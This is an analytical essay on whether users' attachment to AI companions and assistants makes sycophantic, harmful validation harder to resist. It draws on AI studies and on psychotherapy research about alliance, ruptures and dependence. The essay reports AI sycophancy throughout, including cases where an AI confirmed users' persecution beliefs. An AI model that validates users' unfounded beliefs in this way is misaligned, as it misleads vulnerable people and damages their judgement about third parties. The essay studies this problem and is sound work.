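# Does attachment to an AI make harmful validation harder to resist?

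## What the question means and what evidence would answer it

People use conversational AI systems for help with taxes and computer code, but also to talk about their quarrels and fears. Some use apps sold as companions, such as Replika. Others start with a general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and gradually begin confiding in it. Some come to describe the system as a friend or partner. These same systems tend to agree with users, including when they are wrong. Evidence about attachment alone or agreement alone cannot show whether attachment makes the agreement harder to resist, because that depends on how the two combine.

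In an invented case, a user has confided in an AI nearly every night for six months, first about a divorce and then about a father who is losing his memory. The user's sister has taken over the father's bank accounts and is slow to answer messages. One night the user describes this and asks the AI to confirm that the sister is plotting to get the inheritance. The AI has heard only the user's side. It could confirm the plot, decline to judge, or point out that a daughter who was just paying her father's bills would behave in much the same way. If it confirms the plot and the user believes it, the six months of confiding in the AI may be the reason, but the user was already suspicious and might have believed anyone who agreed.

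In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some in which the AI endorsed elaborate stories of persecution, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". But fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

### Attachment, reliance, sycophancy and harmful validation

Attachment means a user's emotional bond with an AI. Its signs include distress at separation, feeling understood by the AI and seeing it as a friend. Some signs are behavioural. In the experiments reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants could choose whether to say goodbye to the AI at the end. About 44% did, and they reported much more distress at parting than those who did not.

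Reliance means turning to the AI for decisions or help and acting on what it says, with or without attachment. A programmer may rely on an assistant all day and feel nothing when the company retires it, while someone else may be fond of a companion app and never ask it for advice. Researchers often blur reliance and attachment. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications and found work on trust, reliance, attachment and dependence scattered under labels that refer to different processes. Questionnaires can also blur them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales of "AI dependence" may confound emotional with functional dependence. Hours of use are no better as a measure. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling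 older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment or with a central role in managing distress.

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. An AI can be sycophantic even when it contradicts the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. An AI that assures them they did nothing wrong is flattering them by disagreeing.

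Harmful validation is affirmation of a belief, a feeling-based conclusion or a plan that leaves the user more wrong or worse off if they go along with it. An example is confirming a user's unfounded belief that their sister is plotting against them. The term is narrower than sycophancy, which also includes usually harmless behavior such as lavish praise for a birthday poem.

Much depends on what the AI affirms. It can acknowledge that the user is frightened, and that it hurts to be shut out of a parent's affairs, without taking any position on the sister. If it agrees that she is after the money, it endorses a claim about a third person. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line. It separates affective sycophancy, which mirrors or inflames an emotion, from informational sycophancy (agreeing with a false fact) and cognitive sycophancy (agreeing with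 a distorted inference, such as that one failed exam ruins a future). Its example of the affective kind is an AI that tells someone furious at a colleague, "You're absolutely right to be that angry". The line can be thin, because that reply also implies the colleague did something to deserve the anger. A workable test is whether the reply would still hold if the user had the facts wrong, as "That sounds frightening" would and "you're right to be frightened of her" would not.

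### The dispute over the word "attachment"

Psychologists disagree about whether people's bonds with AI count as attachment. *AI in Psychotherapy* applies the psychiatrist John Bowlby's 1969 definition to chatbots, but Bowlby had bonds between people in mind. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it as a safe haven in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it, so liking someone or talking to them often is not enough to count as attachment.

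A critical review by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo and their colleagues, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, found that the evidence falls short of that standard. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they took 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, published or posted between 2010 and 2025, and compared their measures with strict definitions. They found personally meaningful connections, but no proof of attachment in the full sense or of a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is related to having a safe haven, but it doesn't show that the students used Replika as a secure base.

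The review is not exhaustive, the logs of its first database search were lost, and it groups together machines as different as animal-shaped care robots and modern language models. It shows that researchers have mostly not demonstrated attachment, but it does not show that attachment is absent. Mitchell and Jeon had already reviewed 30 studies of human-robot interaction in *Exploring Emotional Connections* and, by Dolan's account, made a similar criticism, that such work is rarely grounded in attachment theory.

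Others think the word "attachment" fits. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents attachment science as a clear framework for explaining how chatbots create deep bonds. The best evidence for this view is how users react to loss. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which some users responded with grief when an update changed their companion's personality. *What is Digital Attachment?* takes a middle position. It proposes a separate term for a sustained, emotionally invested bond with a technology that responds or seems to, so that people don't have to call the bond either an addiction or harmless company.

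"Addiction" to AI is a less well established concept than "attachment". Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound construct. Some definitions also make it impossible to study addiction separately from attachment. For example, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* cites work that defines generative AI addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping.

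Researchers can still study the question about validation if they measure each sign of attachment separately. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes Kasturiratna and Hartanto's 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which distinguishes emotional closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. This helps because different parts of a bond could affect users in different ways. Users might believe the AI because they feel understood, or avoid disagreeing with it because they fear losing it.

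### Two rates that multiply

"Attached users come to more harm" can be true for reasons that have nothing to do with resistance. The harm splits into two steps:

harm rate = validation rate × acceptance rate

The validation rate is how often the AI gives harmful validation when the occasion arises, for instance when a user asks it to confirm a false suspicion. The acceptance rate is how often a user who receives harmful validation believes it or acts on it. If an AI validates on 20% of such occasions and users accept the validation 30% of the time, harm follows on 6% of occasions. The table shows how closeness could change that figure. All the numbers in this example and the table are invented.

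| What closeness changes | Validation rate | Acceptance rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| The AI validates more | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| The user accepts more | 20% | 45% | 9% |
| Both | 40% | 45% | 18% |

In the second row, harm doubles although users resist as well as before, so the remedy would be to change the AI's replies. Only the last two rows fit the claim that closeness makes validation harder to resist. In the last row the two changes multiply, so harm triples although neither rate has more than doubled. The formula gives harm per occasion, and a user who confides every night has many more occasions than one who asks for a recipe twice a month.

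Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They mostly measured potential harm, meaning what the conversation could lead a user to believe or do, because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards. In a smaller number of conversations, they found signs of actual harm, such as users adopting conspiracy theories that the AI had validated and then acting on them. Counting bad replies helps a good deal in estimating how often conversations are potentially harmful, but very little in estimating how often actual harm follows.

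### What "harder to resist" means in a formula

Even a difference in acceptance rates does not prove the point. Some attached users may hold the false belief more firmly whatever the AI tells them. To separate that from a real loss of resistance, researchers look for moderation, the case where one factor changes the size of another's effect. The usual model is

Y = b0 + b1·V + b2·A + b3·V·A

Here Y is the outcome, say the percentage of users who end up believing in the plot. V is 1 if the AI validated the suspicion and 0 if it gave a neutral reply. A is attachment, which for simplicity can also be 0 or 1. Then b0 is the percentage of unattached users who believe in the plot after a neutral reply, b1 is how much validation adds to that percentage, and b2 is how much higher the percentage is for attached users after a neutral reply. Finally, b3 is how much more validation adds for attached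 users than for unattached ones, so "harder to resist" means that b3 is above zero.

If b0 is 10, b1 is 20, b2 is 5 and b3 is 10, validation raises the share of unattached users who believe the claim from 10% to 30%, and the share of attached users from 15% to 45%. That is a rise of 20 points for the unattached and 30 for the attached. If b2 is instead 15 and b3 is zero, attached users start at 25%, and validation adds 20 points for both groups. In both cases, 30% of unattached users and 45% of attached users believe the claim after validation, so a study that looked only at people who had received validation could not distinguish the two cases. It would also need a comparison group of attached and unattached users whose AI did not validate the claim.

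Research on AI companionship has found interactions of this kind. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, participants with more separation distress had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future (a coefficient of 0.504). This link was somewhat stronger when the AI was relationship-seeking, meaning that it showed personality, emotion and interest in the user in ways that build a relationship (an interaction of 0.092, which corresponds to b3). However, the outcome was the intention to seek companionship, not belief in false claims.

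### Why correlation misleads

The cheapest study would survey users, measure their attachment and ask how often they follow the AI's advice. A positive correlation would be weak evidence that attachment makes people follow the advice, because the same people may be prone to both. Suppose that lonely users accept 50% of harmful validation and other users 20%, and that attachment has no effect in either group. If 80% of attached users and 30% of unattached users are lonely, attached users will accept 44% and unattached users 29%. This gap is close to the one in the earlier example, but it comes entirely from the difference in loneliness.

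The worry is realistic. Dolan describes a study in which people who worry about rejection in their human relationships reported more problematic chatbot use, which was partly associated with stronger emotional attachment to the software. Sharma and colleagues found higher rates of both potential and actual harm when users showed signs of vulnerability. Loneliness may also be partly a result of use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* summarises a meta-analysis of 21 papers, which found that chatbot use and loneliness reinforce each other. But Silicon Canals reports a survey in four countries in which people with larger social networks were more attached to their AI, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Adjusting for loneliness alone would therefore not be enough.

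Causation can also run the other way, from validation to attachment. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* reports research finding that feeling understood and validated builds people's bonds with chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found in randomised experiments that people trusted a sycophantic AI more than a non-sycophantic one and were more willing to use it again. So a user who readily accepts validation may grow attached because of it, and a later survey would find attachment and acceptance of validation together.

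Experiments can avoid most of these problems. Researchers control what the AI writes, so they can easily randomize whether it validates the user. They can't assign attachment directly, but they can make it more or less likely by randomly assigning people to spend several weeks with either a relationship-seeking or a neutral AI. Everyone must then receive the same test reply. Otherwise, the relationship-seeking AI may also write more agreeable replies, and the results would partly reflect how often the AI validates people rather than how readily they accept validation.

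### Three views of what the bond does

One view is that the bond lowers resistance, because the user trusts a confidant who seems to know them and doubting it risks something they value. Du and colleagues propose that sycophancy does more harm the more it draws on the user's identity and history. In their example, a user wants to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. "That's a great idea" encourages the user less than praise that cites their financial expertise and the care they showed in past conversations. This proposal has not been tested, and personalised praise is not quite the same as a bond. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* extends the concern to psychiatric illness. If this view is right, b3 is clearly positive.

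A rival view is that the content of the reply explains most of the effect and the bond adds little, because people like to hear that they are right, whoever says it. In two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 1,604 participants either read a single reply or had one short conversation with an AI. Sycophantic answers left them surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. The effect varied little with their personality, their attitude to AI or whether the AI wrote like a person or a machine. This is good evidence that validation can influence people without a bond, but poor evidence that a bond would add nothing, because no participant had months of shared history with the experimenters' AI. The rival view predicts a large b1 and a b3 close to zero, with attached users worse off only if they receive more validation or ask for it more often.

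The remaining view comes from psychotherapy, where the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between therapist and client, is supposed to help people hear what they would reject from a stranger. In the sister's case, the user might dismiss a search result about how often families quarrel over money, but listen when the AI that has followed the whole story says the evidence is weak. To test this, researchers need to have the AI disagree with both attached and unattached users, then measure whether the attached users' false beliefs weaken more. Most studies of sycophancy leave out this condition.

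This last view is compatible with the first. A bond might increase the influence of whatever the AI says, true or false, making attached users both easier to mislead and easier to correct. The harm from the bond would then depend largely on the validation rate. The two views conflict only if attachment increases the influence of some responses and not others, for instance if attached users welcome the AI's agreement but take its disagreement as a betrayal.

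## How a bond with a therapist helps clients accept challenge

Psychotherapists sometimes have to tell clients things they don't want to hear. A therapist may ask a client with panic attacks to test whether a racing heart really signals a heart attack, or suggest that a client's rage at a manager has more to do with a parent. Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, argue that such challenges drive change across styles of therapy, and that a bond formed beforehand helps keep the tension of disagreement manageable. A very large body of research is usually cited in support, but most of it tests whether clients who work better with their therapist improve more, not whether a bond helps them accept challenge.

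### Goals, tasks and bond

These researchers measure the therapeutic alliance, which includes more than the bond. In the 1970s the psychologist Edward Bordin defined the alliance as agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them, and a bond of trust and respect between client and therapist. If a client wants quick relief from panic and the therapist wants to explore where it comes from, they disagree about goals. If the client wants to go over the past and the therapist keeps to present problems, they disagree about tasks. If the client feels patronised, the bond is strained. A client can therefore be devoted to a therapist and still have a poor alliance if they have never agreed what the therapy is for.

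The most common measure of the alliance is the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire with versions for clients, therapists and outside observers, and a 12-item short form. Clients rate, for instance, how far they and the therapist agree on which problems to tackle and whether they respect each other, so a high score may reflect fondness, a shared plan or both. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) counted 39 alliance measures in the studies they reviewed for *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, and even the best established ones share less than half of their variance with one another.

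Flückiger and colleagues point out that a strong alliance often results from negotiation, so agreement in Bordin's sense doesn't require the therapist to give way. In their example, from the fifth session of a therapy for anxiety, the client calls the diary of thoughts and situations "damned silly stuff". The therapist grants that the diary is hard work and, without dropping it or insisting on it, asks what exactly seems silly. The client turns out to be afraid of what an honest look might bring up, and unsure whether to discuss the diary at home. They can then work on the client's objection together.

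### How closely the alliance tracks improvement

For their meta-analysis, Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 independent samples with more than 30,000 clients, from studies published between 1978 and 2017. The correlation between alliance and outcome was r = 0.278, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.256 to 0.299. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common:

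0.278² ≈ 0.077

About 8% of the variation in clients' outcomes was associated with differences in their alliance with the therapist. If both measures follow bell curves, this means about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance.

The correlation depends on when researchers measure the alliance. It was 0.22 in the first five sessions, or about 5% of the variance, and 0.30 near the end of therapy. Some of that rise is probably due to clients who already feel better and think well of their therapist for it. The correlation did not differ reliably between the main schools of therapy, but it was weaker in treatment for substance use (0.14). When clients and therapists worked over the internet, by phone or by video, it was about as strong as in person (0.275, from 23 samples), so being in the same room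 does not seem essential.

Later work has found largely similar results. *Psychotherapy Works* reports them for children, couples, families and groups, and also reports that therapists whose alliances are better on average get somewhat better results. This suggests that the correlation is not due only to easy-going clients who would get on with anyone, although therapists who are good at forming alliances may also have other skills that improve results.

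### Does the alliance cause improvement or follow it?

Clients may come to like their therapist because they improved early, in which case the alliance would be a by-product of successful treatment. Researchers can't settle this by assigning some clients to a bad relationship with their therapist, because that would be unethical.

One indirect test is to adjust for how ill clients were at the start and how much they had already improved. In 66 studies that reported results with and without such adjustments, the correlation between alliance and outcome fell only from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference that could easily be chance. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) also found that the link held after adjustment, in 60 samples with 6,061 participants. These results count against the idea that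 the alliance is only a by-product, but the adjustments cover only what the original researchers measured.

Tracking clients from session to session gives a better test. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, reanalysed 17 datasets from nine countries, with 5,350 patients, covering the first seven sessions. They compared each patient with that same patient's own average. In simplified form, their model was

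S(next) = b0 + b1·A(now) + b2·S(now)

Here S is the severity of symptoms and A is the strength of the alliance, both in standard deviations from the patient's own average. The coefficient b1 measures how well a stronger alliance than usual in one session predicts milder symptoms at the next, given how the patient was already doing. Its estimated value was −0.065, meaning that after a session with an alliance one standard deviation above the patient's average, symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower than the model would otherwise predict.

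The effect also ran the other way, since patients who arrived with worse symptoms than usual rated the alliance lower by the end of that session (−0.148). This effect is about twice as large as the alliance's effect on symptoms, but the two aren't directly comparable. The larger one covers about 50 minutes and the smaller one about a week, over which the benefit of a good session could fade.

Comparing each patient with themselves over time rules out the effects of stable differences between patients, such as a trusting temperament or long-standing loneliness, which would confound a survey of AI users. Week-to-week changes could still affect the results. Good news from work, for example, could improve both a patient's mood and their view of the therapist, and the same patient rated both here. The most reasonable interpretation is that the alliance contributes a little to improvement and improvement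 contributes to the alliance. The study describes this as an upward spiral, in which small gains in each support further gains in the other.

### Ruptures, open and silent

Challenge can strain the alliance, and psychotherapy researchers call any such strain a rupture, from a small tension to a breakdown. Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag (2022), in *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World*, distinguish withdrawal from confrontation. In withdrawal, the client moves away from the therapist by going silent, changing the subject, talking in abstractions or grudgingly going along. In confrontation, the client moves against the therapist by criticizing or trying to take control. Clients who withdraw protect the relationship but give up some of their own view, whereas clients who confront protect their view at the expense of the relationship. Many ruptures mix the two, and therapists withdraw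 and confront as well.

Patients report fewer ruptures than trained observers see. According to Muran and colleagues, patients report ruptures in 37% to 42% of cases when asked directly, but observers have found signs of withdrawal in every session they rated and signs of confrontation in 43% to 91% of sessions. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) describes a study of 151 sessions with five patients. The patients reported ruptures in 42% of sessions and observers saw them in 77%, with no significant association between the two. A client who says "you're right" may therefore have accepted the point or may only want to drop the subject. Anyone who measures acceptance by asking people whether they agree will sometimes mistake withdrawal for acceptance.

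Ruptures in the alliance between client and therapist tend to go with worse outcomes. In *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.21 between ruptures and outcome, or about 4% of the variance. They included only four studies with 301 clients, and could not examine whether repairing a rupture changes its effect.

### How a therapist repairs a rupture

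Repair begins when somebody notices the strain, which is hard when the client hides it. Muran and colleagues advise therapists to use their own feelings, such as boredom or anxiety, as a guide. In a case that Safran and colleagues describe, the smoothness of the sessions was a warning sign. A 26-year-old client called Liz seemed to be doing well, but her therapist noticed that he felt pressed to keep asking her concrete questions so that the sessions would run smoothly, and he began to wonder whether she felt much about what she was telling him.

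The therapist then talks with the client about their conversation while it is going on, which researchers call metacommunication. For example, the therapist might ask, "What's happening between us right now?" When Liz's therapist told her that he kept asking questions to keep things smooth, and that he worried this was stopping her from talking about what mattered, she answered that he was the doctor.

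Next, the therapist and client explore the rupture. If this goes well, a client who has withdrawn moves from vague discontent to a plain statement such as "I don't find this task helpful", and a client who has attacked the therapist moves from blame to expressing the hurt behind it. Clients often become afraid partway through and pull back, and the therapist then has to explore that as well. In Liz's case, asking what "the doctor" meant to her revealed a habit of working out what men wanted, giving it to them, and resenting them afterwards.

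Repair also involves the therapist taking at least partial responsibility for the problem, which *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists among the core strategies. Muran and colleagues add that neither side should take all the responsibility. A therapist who apologises for everything, including a fair challenge, in effect withdraws that challenge.

For the comparison with AI, the most important part of a repair is what happens to the disputed task. In one kind of repair, the therapist explains again why the task is worth doing, and the client agrees to it. In another, they find out what got in the way and design a different task with the same purpose. For example, a client who saw no point in recording thoughts might help design a record that makes more sense. Therapists can also change the task without discussing it.

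Some repairs concede more to the client. Safran and colleagues give the example of a therapist who challenges a client's way of thinking, encounters a rupture, and shifts to validating the client's experience. This is sensible as a pause. Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) found that interventions aimed at change got lower ratings for use during a rupture but good ratings for use in later sessions. However, if the therapist never returns to the challenge, the client may learn that getting upset makes it stop, which is about as close as ordinary repair comes to sycophancy.

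### What repair and training achieve

In 2018 Eubanks, Muran and Safran pooled 11 studies with 1,314 patients. The book chapter *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019) reports that patients in these studies whose ruptures were repaired did better than those whose ruptures were not, with a correlation of 0.29. The confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.47, so repair could account for anywhere from 1% to 22% of the variance in outcome. The 2011 review by Safran and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.24, but from three studies and 148 patients.

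The way some researchers detect repair weakens the finding further. They look for a drop in a patient's alliance score followed by a recovery. One study counted a rupture when the score on the Working Alliance Inventory fell by at least a point, and a repair when it came back to within a quarter of a point in three to five sessions. Such scores show that the relationship recovered but not why. The therapist may have worked through the disagreement or simply dropped it, or the patient may have had a good month and rated everything higher.

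If repairing ruptures causes patients to improve, training therapists to do it should help their patients, but the evidence that it does is weak. Across six studies with 276 trainees and supervisees, the correlation between training and patient outcome was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero. Safran and colleagues had earlier reported 0.65 from eight studies, but that figure came from comparing patients before and after therapy, so it included the effect of everything else that helped them. Training seemed to work better in brief treatments, when it was closer to cognitive behavioural therapy, and in samples where fewer patients had personality disorders.

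The training is fairly demanding. In the programme that Muran and colleagues developed, therapists study videos of sessions, act out difficult moments and practise noticing their own anxiety, which might otherwise lead them to avoid a client's anger or despair. Muran and colleagues report that the training improves how therapists and clients interact. Repair may not suit every client, though. In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) propose making it the centre of treatment for some clients, adding it to another treatment for others, and leaving it out for the rest. They say this scheme still needs testing.

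### Feeling understood as a reason to listen

The alliance studies do not explain why a bond would make anyone readier to learn. Peter Fonagy, a psychologist and psychoanalyst at University College London, and his colleagues offer an explanation based on epistemic trust, the readiness to treat what another person says as reliable and relevant to oneself. On their account, people are reasonably wary of what others tell them, because others can be mistaken or self-serving. When a therapist describes a client's experience accurately, the client feels understood and takes this as a sign that what the therapist says next will be relevant to them. The client then becomes less wary and can take in something new and try it out with other people.

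In this theory, validation prepares the client to learn, but a therapist who only validated would teach the client nothing. The theory also suggests that clients who feel understood may trust a therapist too readily. If a therapist describes your fear exactly, you have good evidence that the therapist understands it, but much weaker evidence that the therapist is right about other things, such as your sister.

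In 2021, Chloe Campbell, Fonagy and colleagues published a questionnaire meant to distinguish healthy from unhealthy openness to others. *Epistemic Trust, Mistrust and Credulity Questionnaire (ETMCQ) validation in French language* explains that the questionnaire measures three separate attitudes, which people rate on a seven-point scale.

| Attitude | What it means | What a typical item expresses |
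|---|---|---|
| Epistemic trust | Selective openness to learning from others | Information is easier to absorb from someone who knows me well |
| Epistemic mistrust | Treating sources as unreliable and resisting influence | Too much faith in what people say leads to getting hurt |
| Epistemic credulity | Little vigilance, and uncertainty about one's own view | I am easily persuaded of things I did not believe before |

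Campbell and colleagues found that people with more adversity in childhood scored higher on both mistrust and credulity. Someone who is unsure whom to believe could plausibly show both, rejecting sound advice from one person and accepting bad advice from another. *Utilization of Mental Health Provision, Epistemic Stance and Comorbid Psychopathology* describes high credulity as a possible source of vulnerability to misinformation and exploitation. A stronger bond might make such a client easier to influence without improving their judgement about what to accept.

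Researchers are still revising the questionnaire. *Replicability or revision?*, which re-examined the German version, reports that the original 18 items fitted the data poorly and that Campbell and colleagues modified the scale as a result. Many later studies use 15 items, and Riedl, Delamain and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust this short scale?*, tested a version with only six. Rodriguez Quiroga, Peña Loray and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the Argentine version of the epistemic trust, mistrust, and credulity questionnaire*, note that most writing on epistemic trust has been theoretical. The scale also measures a person's general tendencies, so it can't show whether a bond with a particular therapist makes a client more discerning or more gullible. It relies on self-report as well, and credulous people may not know that they are credulous.

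### An invented session

Suppose the person whose sister took over their father's bank accounts had confided in a therapist instead of an AI. After six months of sessions, the client says that the sister is plotting to get the inheritance.

The therapist first acknowledges the client's feelings, saying, "It hurts to hear so little about your own father, and I can see how angry you are." This is true whatever the sister is doing. The therapist then disputes the client's conclusion about her, saying, "She has the accounts and she's slow to answer, but I don't think that tells us she's after the money. She might just be swamped."

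The client looks at the floor and says, "Fine. You're probably right." The therapist takes this as withdrawal and says, "You went quiet when I said that. Did it land badly?" After a while the client says, "You sound like her. She always has an explanation."

The therapist could end the strain by conceding that the sister may well be doing something wrong. The client would feel supported and the bond would recover, but the therapist would have endorsed an unchecked accusation. Instead, the therapist says, "I jumped to her side of it before I'd heard all of yours. I can see why that stung." The therapist is apologizing for the timing, not withdrawing the argument, and goes on, "I still don't think we know what she's doing, though. What would settle it?" They agree that the client will ask to see the last three bank statements.

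The therapist has no more access to the sister than an AI would. The statements may show payments to a care agency or transfers to the sister's own account, in which case the client was right but had little evidence. While repairing the relationship, the therapist kept working on finding out which it was, and the six months of trust may be why the client returned to that task instead of leaving.

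### Better by what measure

If this client's depression lifted over the next two months, a typical alliance study would record a good outcome, whatever the bank statements showed. The studies that Flückiger and colleagues pooled in 2018 used 35 different outcome measures, and the common ones covered depression, other symptoms, problems with other people, risky behaviour and dropping out of treatment. On most of these, a client who ends therapy happier but still wrongly believes that the sister is a thief would do better than one who has corrected that belief but remains sad. A Canadian trial with 35 people with psychosis is a rare partial exception, because it measured insight as well as dropout and self-esteem. Insight in psychosis usually means awareness of being ill, which is closer to accuracy but doesn't involve checking each belief.

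For some problems, clients feel better when their beliefs become more accurate. Someone who learns that a racing heart is harmless has a truer belief and fewer panic attacks. But when a client's distress depends on a story about someone who is not in the room, the client can easily feel better without the story becoming more accurate. To find out whether a bond helps people accept challenge, researchers would need to record which belief the therapist disputed, whether the client gave it up, and whether it was false. Studies of the therapeutic alliance seldom record any of these.

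## How trust in a therapist can lead clients to accept what is wrong

In the invented session, the therapist guessed that the sister might just be very busy. If the bank statements show transfers to the sister's own account, that guess was wrong, and a client who trusted the therapist enough to drop the matter would be worse off. Therapists misjudge people they have never met, choose methods that don't suit a client, and sometimes hold mistaken theories about how the mind works. A bond with the therapist could make these errors worse, because the client may notice an error but keep quiet, so the therapist never finds out, or may come to believe it.

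### Objections that clients keep to themselves

The psychologist David Rennie studied what clients think during a session but don't say. Right after a session, the client listened to or watched a recording of it with an interviewer and described what they had been thinking. *Clients' Accounts of Resistance in Counselling* (Rennie, 1994) draws on 16 such interviews with 14 clients, mostly university students, who had been seeing experienced counsellors for six weeks to more than two years. All were strongly inclined to defer to their counsellor. Ten described resisting the counsellor at some point, and the article follows three who disagreed with their counsellor's whole approach.

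Jack wanted to talk about himself, but his counsellor kept returning to his family. Instead of objecting, Jack made a veiled dig at the counsellor, who was also a professor, and then quickly backed off. When the counsellor urged him at the end to take responsibility for his life, Jack agreed, but he told the interviewer that he probably wouldn't act on it. Audrey wanted practical tips for dealing with her mother but was given role play instead. She said nothing, partly because the counselling was helping somewhat and she didn't want to jeopardise it, and partly because she thought the counsellor might have seen something she had missed.

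Paul's counsellor chatted about her own experiences, and he couldn't see a method in it. He wondered whether she was secretly following one, in which case even her drifting might be a sign of skill. He also suspected that she would agree with almost anything he said, and partly wished she were less supportive. But he worried that he might lose his bond with her if he spoke up, and he felt that he shouldn't make things difficult for someone who was helping him.

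Paul's reasons are mostly about the relationship. Jack's are more about authority ("He's the professional so I should defer maybe"), and Audrey's are more about self-doubt and the hope of more help. All three had a strained alliance with their counsellor, so a good bond can't have been the main reason for their silence. People may fear losing a relationship that isn't especially good. Deferring can also help a client. Audrey's counsellor asked her to speak as a price tag from her dream. She went along reluctantly, but a slip of the tongue gave her an insight that surprised her.

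Three cases can't show how common such silence is, and Rennie doesn't generalise from them to other clients.

### Lying to be polite

Some clients lie to their therapists as well as staying silent. In a 2016 survey, the psychologists Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 547 therapy clients whether they had lied to their therapist about any of 58 topics. According to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, 93% had lied about at least one topic and 6% about more than 20. The most common lie, which 54% admitted, was about how bad they felt.

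About 73% of the clients had lied about the therapy itself. Many had pretended to like the therapist's comments or to find the therapy effective. They typically lied to be polite, to avoid upsetting the therapist, or because the topic was uncomfortable. They were most thoroughly dishonest when they had romantic or sexual feelings for the therapist, or wanted to stop therapy and didn't admit it.

The 93% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes clients who told only one untruth on any of the 58 topics. The figures also don't show whether clients with a stronger bond lie more. A client who is fond of the therapist has more reason to spare their feelings, but also more reason to trust them with an unwelcome truth. Politeness, which people also show to strangers, could by itself explain much of the pretence.

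A therapist who hears from a client that a mistaken suggestion was helpful is likely to repeat it, whatever the client's motive for saying so. Clients who pretend to like a therapist's suggestions may also report on a questionnaire that they agree with the therapist about the tasks of therapy, which could distort research on the alliance.

### Clients who depend on their therapist

Dependence lets a therapist's errors take hold more directly, since a client who leaves decisions to the therapist is less likely to catch a bad one. Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018) gave 742 outpatients in the Netherlands a questionnaire to measure this dependence (*Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*). Its final 18 items cover submission to the therapist's guidance ("Actually, my therapist knows better than I do what is good for me"), the need for contact (including dread of ending therapy),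 and the sense that nothing else could help ("Only my therapist can help me with my problems").

They also asked about closeness, with items such as "My therapist really understands me". They had expected these items to measure dependence but decided the items described an ordinary, healthy bond. The two scores were positively correlated (0.53) but related in opposite ways to how patients were doing.

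| | Bond part of the alliance score | Severity of symptoms | Hope and sense of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 0.28 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| Closeness | 0.72 | −0.20 | 0.18 |

Dependent patients had somewhat worse symptoms and less hope, while those who felt close to their therapist had somewhat milder symptoms and more hope. A scale that mixed items on dependence and closeness might show no relation to symptoms because the two opposite associations would cancel out.

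It isn't clear whether dependence harms patients. Those with worse symptoms may be more dependent because they need more help, and Geurtzen and colleagues questioned each patient only once, so they couldn't tell whether the dependence or the symptoms came first. They suggest that dependence could improve treatment, because dependent patients may be more open to a therapist's suggestions. Their study didn't test whether patients followed those suggestions, and the same openness would presumably make patients as receptive to bad advice as to good.

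Results on outcomes are also mixed. *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* (Glanert, Sürig and colleagues, 2021) followed 100 patients through an eight-week day programme for depression and found signs that more dependent patients did worse. An earlier study by Geurtzen's group found no significant link between dependence and outcome. *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program* reports that more dependent inpatients with chronic depression responded worse to treatment, but 61% of the patients had a personality disorder, which could explain both the dependence and the worse response.

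The programme that Glanert and colleagues studied offered two kinds of therapy. In one, therapists worked intensively on their relationship with each patient and said how the patient's behaviour made them feel. In the other, they kept more distance and concentrated on worry and rumination. Patients became about equally dependent in both. This suggests that closeness alone doesn't create dependence, but the evidence is weak because clinicians and patients chose the therapy together and the more distant therapists may have formed bonds too. The patients' distress and their sense of having nowhere else to turn seem at least as likely as closeness to explain their dependence.

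### Memories that a therapist suggests

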